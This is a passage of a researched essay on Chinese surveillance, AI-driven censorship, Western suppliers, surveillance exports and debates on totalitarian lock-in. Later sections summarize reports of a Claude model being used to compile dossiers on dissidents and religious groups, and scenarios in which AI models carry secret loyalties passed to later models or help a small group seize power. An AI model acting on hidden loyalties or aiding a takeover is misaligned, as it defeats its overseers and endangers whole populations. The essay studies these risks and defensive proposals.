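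Police made many of the protesters sign blank arrest warrants, in effect a promise not to protest again. They later reconstructed some protesters' networks on WeChat and arrested them a second time, looking for links to "foreign forces". Many were young women, and the police asked some about their book clubs and sexual orientation. According to families and friends, dozens were still in detention or held at undisclosed locations when Thornton wrote in early 2023.

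This closely matches Lin's description of a state that is all-seeing in retrospect. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it made taking part much more dangerous afterwards, which may deter future protests. Protesters also adapt, and some had learned from Hong Kong's demonstrators to wear masks, pay in cash and switch off their phones before leaving home. The police methods also support Pei's argument, since cameras were only one of several tools and much of the work was calling people in, searching their phones and questioning them.

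### Can language models replace informants and censors?

All of this happened before large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were in wide use. Older surveillance software could match a face or spot a banned word, but a language model can read a conversation, summarize it and judge its tone, which is much closer to what an informant or a censor does. If language models do this work well, the state may be able to watch more people than Pei thinks.

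The change is clearest in censorship. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, making it cheaper for those companies to obey the law. But when the researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they found companies still hiring people for their cultural and political judgment. The researchers expect companies to need less of this human judgment as AI improves.

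Ryan and colleagues' evidence on surveillance is more mixed. They report that the government is developing, and in some cases testing, models to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, audio and video. Most commercial models aren't good enough in these languages, so the state is paying for new ones. Such models would matter a great deal in Xinjiang and Tibet, where monitoring private speech has required people who know the language. But testing doesn't show that the models are in routine use, and procurement documents and company filings are better evidence of what officials want and what companies promise than of how well a product works. The same caution applies to courts, which the government is pushing to use AI to recommend verdicts and sentences.

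Demand for such tools may grow. Radio Free Asia's *Explained* (2026) describes a law on ethnic unity, in force since July 1, 2026, that covers minorities' identity, language and religion and extends to people outside China. The law gives officials another reason to monitor minorities, but it is not evidence that they are using language models to enforce it.

There is better evidence that AI has actually been used against targets abroad. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group suspected of being aligned with the Chinese government had used its model, Claude, for intelligence work between December 2025 and August 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarizes the findings. The group had Claude write dossiers and daily reports on Catholic cardinals in Asia, Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan organizations and Falun Gong practitioners.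 Other people, linked to China's police and state security, used it to target organizers of Tiananmen commemorations. OpenAI had earlier reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

These cases are a real problem for the view that surveillance must remain labor-intensive. Pei told Cheung that China finds it much harder to watch people abroad because it lacks the organization and leverage it has at home. Claude helped the operators with part of that work by turning public profiles and posts into files on people. Still, neither company's disclosure shows how much labor this saved or whether it led to anyone's arrest. Hong Kong's planned "AI City Brain", which Human Rights in China discusses in the same report, is even weaker evidence. The government announced the system in September 2026 as a way to combine data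 from across the city, and a senior official has said it is not meant for surveillance.

Inside China, language models could take over much of the *xinxiyuan*'s work, since most of their reports describe the general mood rather than particular dissidents. A model can pick up much of that mood from social media. But it can't visit people at home in March, and it will learn little about those who no longer say what they think anywhere a machine might read it.

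Censorship may also make the models themselves less useful for this. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard under which companies that offer generative AI services must reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal or undesirable", a category that includes political content. The police could use models built under different rules. But an official who asks an ordinary Chinese chatbot what the public thinks of the Party may get a poor answer, because its developers had to filter out much of the relevant training data.

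## How is this evidence used in debates on surveillance policy, concentration of power and lock-in?

### American suppliers

American policymakers have argued for years about their country's part in building China's surveillance system. Lin traced the system's suppliers for the book, and told The China Project that Western companies were involved from the start. Around 2000, Sun Microsystems, Cisco, Siemens and Canada's Nortel attended one of China's first trade fairs for police equipment. Sun later sold the police a system that helped them build their first national fingerprint database.

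Twenty years later, American companies were mostly selling components. Lin found that Seagate and Western Digital hard drives stored the data, and that the facial recognition ran on Nvidia and Intel chips because China then made none powerful enough to replace them. The American firms Fidelity, Silver Lake and Qualcomm were also among the early investors in SenseTime, whose software Lin had watched labeling pedestrians.

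A later Associated Press investigation, Kang (2025), *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, goes much further, reporting that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the system. Kang lists leaked emails, confidential government and corporate documents, procurement records and more than 100 interviews as sources, but not *Surveillance State*. The investigation therefore looks like largely independent support for Lin's findings, though Lin may have read some of the same procurement records.

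The investigation is particularly useful on software. In 2009, IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defense contractor, on the Golden Shield, the main national policing system. One of Huadi's blueprints for the project included the words "Consolidate Communist Party rule". After deadly riots in Xinjiang that July, IBM cited the riots in a pamphlet and promised Chinese officials technology to "prevent problems before they happen". The pamphlet is much stronger evidence of responsibility than a hard drive found in a police server, because IBM was advertising the use that critics object to. IBM later licensed a Shanghai company to sell its i2 analysis software to Chinese police. IBM calls these dealings "old, stale interactions" and says it has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015.

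American law didn't clearly forbid most of this. After the Tiananmen killings, the United States banned exports of military and policing gear to China, but the ban doesn't account for newer technology or general-purpose products that police can also use. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer, told the AP that its findings fell into "the kind of gray area that we put in exams".

Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. Nvidia's graphics chips were originally made for video games, but now almost anyone working on AI wants them. In 2022, the week the United States restricted one of these chips, Lin searched for it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and found several sellers. Surveillance companies can also buy through a third country. Lin still thinks it is "a bit of a cop-out" for manufacturers to say they can't know who their final customers are. She wants the United States to put more resources into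 enforcement and make agreements with its allies so that they don't sell products that it restricts.

It is rather late for controls on basic equipment to have much effect. Kang reports that American sales slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions over Xinjiang, and that Chinese companies have built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it. Advanced chips are probably the main exception. In July 2025, 20 former officials and security experts wrote a letter opposing sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China because they expected the chips to reach the Chinese military and intelligence services, whoever bought them. Nvidia replied that it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance and does not work with police in China.

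The AP's findings prompted Senator Josh Hawley to threaten technology companies with subpoenas, according to Value the Markets' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role*. Lin and Chin's book had made much of the same case three years earlier, but he was not responding to it.

### Uganda and the limits of export

China now exports surveillance systems. In 2019, Uganda's police bought one from the Chinese company Huawei for $126 million. Chin described the sale to The China Project. Huawei had given President Yoweri Museveni a few cameras in about 2015 as a starter kit. A year or two later, Bobi Wine, a popular singer turned opposition leader, began to rally young Ugandans, and Museveni told his security chief to find a system that would give him more political control. China's ambassador helped with the sale and invited Ugandan police to Beijing, where they visited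 the Ministry of Public Security. Huawei later stationed employees at Ugandan police headquarters to fix problems.

A Canadian company also bid for the contract. Museveni wanted the system for his own reasons and might have bought one even if Huawei had refused to sell. But Chin thinks Beijing was also pushing. In his view, China doesn't much care how its customers use the equipment, and mainly wants the world to accept that authoritarian governments may use it for control. Lin gave a commercial reason, saying China already has so many cameras that manufacturers such as Hikvision and Dahua will need customers abroad.

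Chin and Lin nevertheless told China Leadership Monitor that no other country had come "remotely close" to matching China. Besides the large trained bureaucracy, they pointed to China's central identity database, which holds the name, age, address and biometric photograph of every adult. The United States has nothing like it. Facial recognition cameras need such named photographs to identify people. Without them, the cameras can detect that the same person has returned, but not who that person is.

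Pei's explanation, which he gave to Democracy Paradox, is that a Leninist party (a disciplined, top-down party on the Soviet model) can count on people to carry out its orders, whereas a military or personal dictatorship often can't. Such a party also controls much of the economy, so if it runs a company with 10,000 employees, it can tell the managers to set up a spying network there.

These are good reasons to doubt that Huawei can sell another government a surveillance system like Xinjiang's. They are less reassuring about the surveillance of an opposition leader such as Bobi Wine, because watching one politician and his circle takes far fewer people and far less data than watching a whole region. AI may also reduce the clerical work involved. A government's system could fall well short of China's and still do what the government bought it to do.

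### Surveillance in the United States

Chin and Lin also reported on American policing, and The China Project's host asked whether this might dilute their criticism of China. Chin replied that they wanted the fullest picture possible. He had followed Kaitlin Jackson, a Bronx public defender, through one of the first American criminal cases to depend on facial recognition. Her client was accused of stealing socks from a TJ Maxx store and brandishing a box cutter at a guard, and prosecutors charged him after someone ran a security camera image through the software. Chin said police like the technology partly because it "takes responsibility out of your hands".

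He also warned in 2022 that police in states with abortion bans could ask Google for data on who had visited clinics or searched for information about abortion, or buy such data from brokers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites a 2025 report by 404 Media of a similar case, in which a Texas officer searched license plate cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion.

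The network those cameras belong to, run by the American company Flock Safety, is one of six AI systems that Sania and colleagues compare. The others are British facial recognition vans, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, Israel's Lavender targeting system, Russia's Sfera and the central police platform in Xinjiang. The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They found weak oversight and the pooling of data from many sources in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between the two.

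Sania and colleagues also found a difference that they play down in their conclusion. They link only the Russian and Chinese systems to what they call anticipatory repression, which is close to Pei's preventive repression. Only Xinjiang's platform combines explicit ethnic classification with predictions from behavior. Pei makes a similar distinction, and told Democracy Paradox that surveillance in an authoritarian state is mainly for watching political threats. American police sometimes use surveillance politically too, since Sania and colleagues cite the Electronic Frontier Foundation on police using Flock's network to watch protesters. But Amsterdam dropped its fraud program after tests showed that it did worse than the existing process without AI. Officials in Xinjiang seem very unlikely to publish such a test, let alone act on it.

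The researchers examined only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information existed, so their findings cannot show how common any of this is. Sania and colleagues use much of the same kind of Chinese evidence as Lin and Chin, but their reference list includes neither reporter. The book would have helped them with the example of China's social credit system, which they describe as AI mass surveillance that scores behavior. Chin told The China Project that there is no single score or system, that most of it consists of court blacklists of people who haven't paid their debts, and that it hardly uses AI.

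### Could surveillance make a regime permanent?

The lock-in debate is about whether a set of rulers or values could become so entrenched that it lasted for a very long time. The worst case is stable totalitarianism, in which a regime that demands complete obedience from everybody survives for many centuries or indefinitely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. It does not cite Lin and Chin in its text or notes, but its argument parallels theirs.

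Past totalitarian regimes fell to some combination of outside rivals, resistance at home and failed succession. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, and the Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. To last indefinitely, a regime would have to overcome all three dangers, and 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could help with each. It could give one state a decisive military lead and find resistance movements before they became a threat. A dictator could also leave an AI in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death.

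Lin and Chin's evidence is about domestic resistance. Xinjiang shows that a state can use surveillance to make organized opposition extremely difficult for a whole population, at least for some years. Even on this question the support is partial, because the zero-Covid protests began despite the surveillance and police traced many protesters only afterwards. Pei told Democracy Paradox that surveillance would remain "a major obstacle" to democratic forces in China but would not decide the outcome.

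Cameras do little against the other two dangers, foreign armies and disputes over who rules next. The AI-equipped system that Chin and Lin describe developed under a single leader, Xi Jinping, so nobody has yet seen how it would be used in a struggle to succeed him. Rival factions might well use it against each other.

The idea that AI could solve the succession problem comes from a different line of work. 80,000 Hours names *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the most extensive discussion it has found. The report argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) would make it technically feasible to preserve values or institutions indefinitely. People would build AI systems to pursue those values and then keep the systems from changing. A human successor may reinterpret a founder's wishes or stop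 caring about them, but an AI's goals are stored as data. A regime could therefore keep many copies, repair corrupted ones with error-correcting software, and move them to new hardware as the old wore out.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares AI that can be copied exactly with constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the texts unchanged. AI might be more dangerous because it could carry out its own instructions, while a constitution depends on people to do so. However, exact copying would also preserve mistakes. If the builders had failed to give the AI the goals they intended, the regime would have locked in something else, possibly including its own removal.

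80,000 Hours puts the chance of this kind of entrenchment over roughly the next century at about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 330. It multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone will try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A steady risk of 0.3 percent a century would add up to about 3 percent over ten centuries, which is closer to Caplan's figure, but there is no particular reason to think the risk would be steady if it depends mainly on when advanced AI arrives.

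Neither number deserves much weight. The researcher David Althaus quoted the 80,000 Hours estimate as about 1 in 30,000, so either the organization later raised it about ninetyfold or he misread it. He put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling a substantial part of humanity's future considerably higher, and suggested he might disagree with the article about how motivated other countries would be to prevent this.

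The calculation still shows how much Lin and Chin's evidence could matter. If their reporting convinced someone that entrenchment was certain to become technically possible, which would be a large overreaction, the total would rise only to about 1.25 percent. If that person also became certain that someone would try, it would reach 5 percent. It could go no higher, because the last number is the chance of beating every rival and then staying in power, and Lin and Chin have no evidence about that.

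### Replacing the people rulers depend on

Even with nearly perfect surveillance, a ruler would need people to act on it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, all of whom can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer need to persuade or frighten them, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their power.

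Lin and Chin's reporting strongly supports the premise that repression has required many people, since even Xinjiang's system depended on a great many guards and civil servants. It contains little evidence that AI could remove that need. Software could replace the staff who watched City Eye's screens for litter, but replacing an army would be far harder.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. In the first, a head of state fills the army and the government with AI systems loyal to one person. In the second, the loyalty is secret. The chief executive of an AI company might have its AI workers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later models, until the military was using models that would turn on the government when told to. In the third, a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use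 it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military systems.

All three would require AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025. The first two would also require governments or armies to adopt it. Military leaders have good reasons to be cautious about doing so, but Davidson and colleagues think competition could rush them. They also note that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, so the plotters would not have to control the whole army.

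Concern about AI and concentration of power extends beyond countries that are already authoritarian. Davidson and colleagues think a coup could happen in an established democracy, and would be especially dangerous in the country that leads the world in AI, which they take to be the United States. A government that took over this way might have built nothing like Xinjiang's checkpoints beforehand, but it could add surveillance afterwards to stay in power.

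### Proposals and the danger of central oversight

Most proposals try to keep information or power divided. Sania and colleagues want strict limits on how government agencies share data and how long they keep it. In effect, democracies would create by law the data islands that frustrate officials in China. But they found that Flock's network escapes oversight partly because it is fragmented, with so many police departments and private customers that nobody clearly answers for it. They therefore also want regulation of the companies, public information about how the systems work, and performance standards that a system must meet before officials try it out.

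Davidson and colleagues apply the same principle to AI itself. They want developers to check models for secret loyalties, write rules that stop models from helping with a coup, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power. These measures are designed mainly for democracies, where a legislature can demand information and a court can enforce a contract. The measures would be much harder to apply in China, where the Party controls the legislature and the courts.

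Lin told The China Project that countries, including China, should agree on a global standard for technologies such as AI-equipped cameras. She believes that China wants to be a responsible global player and has acted on its own partly because no accepted rules exist. Her host was not optimistic. Her proposal is also in some tension with Chin's account of Chinese exports, because if China mainly wants other countries to accept authoritarian uses of surveillance, it could use the negotiations to write that acceptance into the standard.

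More ambitious plans would have an international body monitor all advanced AI development, perhaps with the power to shut systems down remotely. This could stop a dictator from secretly building a decisive lead, but it would also create an institution worth capturing, with no outside rivals to bring it down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a global government's constitution, enforced by AI, could last for an extremely long time. Caplan puts the risk of long-lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 percent if it falls to one.

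Those numbers are guesses too, and they concern world government, which is far more than a treaty on AI would require. Inspectors who could look inside data centers but commanded no army or police would be much less useful to a would-be dictator, but they would also have less power to stop one. 80,000 Hours says it isn't sure how to weigh these effects. It suggests working out which risks need global institutions and leaving the rest to individual states. Davidson and colleagues would similarly avoid merging a country's AI development into a single project unless it was necessary to reduce some other risk.
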